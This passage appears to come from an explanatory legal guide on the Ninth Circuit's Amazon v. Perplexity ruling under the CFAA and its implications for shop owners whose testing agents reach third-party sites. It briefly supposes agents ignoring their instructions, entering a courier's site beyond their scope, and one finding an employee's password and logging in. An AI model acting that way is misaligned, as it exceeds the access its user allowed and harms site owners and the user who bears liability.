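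The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person or organisation, and that the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. On those facts, the court held that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

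Smith stressed that the decision was narrow. It concerned a temporary ban and the evidence so far, and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like negligence). It also didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended actions, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

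Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It had also begun blocking Meta's agent Muse and notifying customers that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they accepted. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

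The August ruling is mixed news for a shop owner whose testing agent enters the courier's site. If the court's reasoning applies, she is the one who accessed the courier's computers, rather than the company that made the agent. That doesn't mean she broke the law. To win a CFAA claim, the courier would also have to show that:

- she accessed its computers intentionally, which she could dispute if her scope statement told the agent to test only her own shop
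- the access was unauthorised, which is easier to show for a staff login page than for a parcel search open to everyone
- she obtained information from a protected computer, a term that covers most computers connected to the internet
- the courier lost at least $5,000 within a year

The ruling doesn't settle whose intention counts when an agent ignores its instructions. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize people for using the Assistant on Amazon, but those people had sent it to their own accounts. It would be a very different case if an agent found a courier employee's password and logged in.

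The agent's maker may also have less legal protection if it runs the browser on its own servers, as many hosted testing services do. The maker's computers then contact the courier's site directly, which Perplexity's did not. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that developers face more legal risk when their agents don't go through the user's computer.

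The owner and the testing company could therefore each blame the other for the same visit. According to the alert on Mondaq, disputes between users and the companies that run their agents are a greater risk than disputes with banks. The owner's contract for a hosted tester should state who pays if the tester buys something or enters another company's site.
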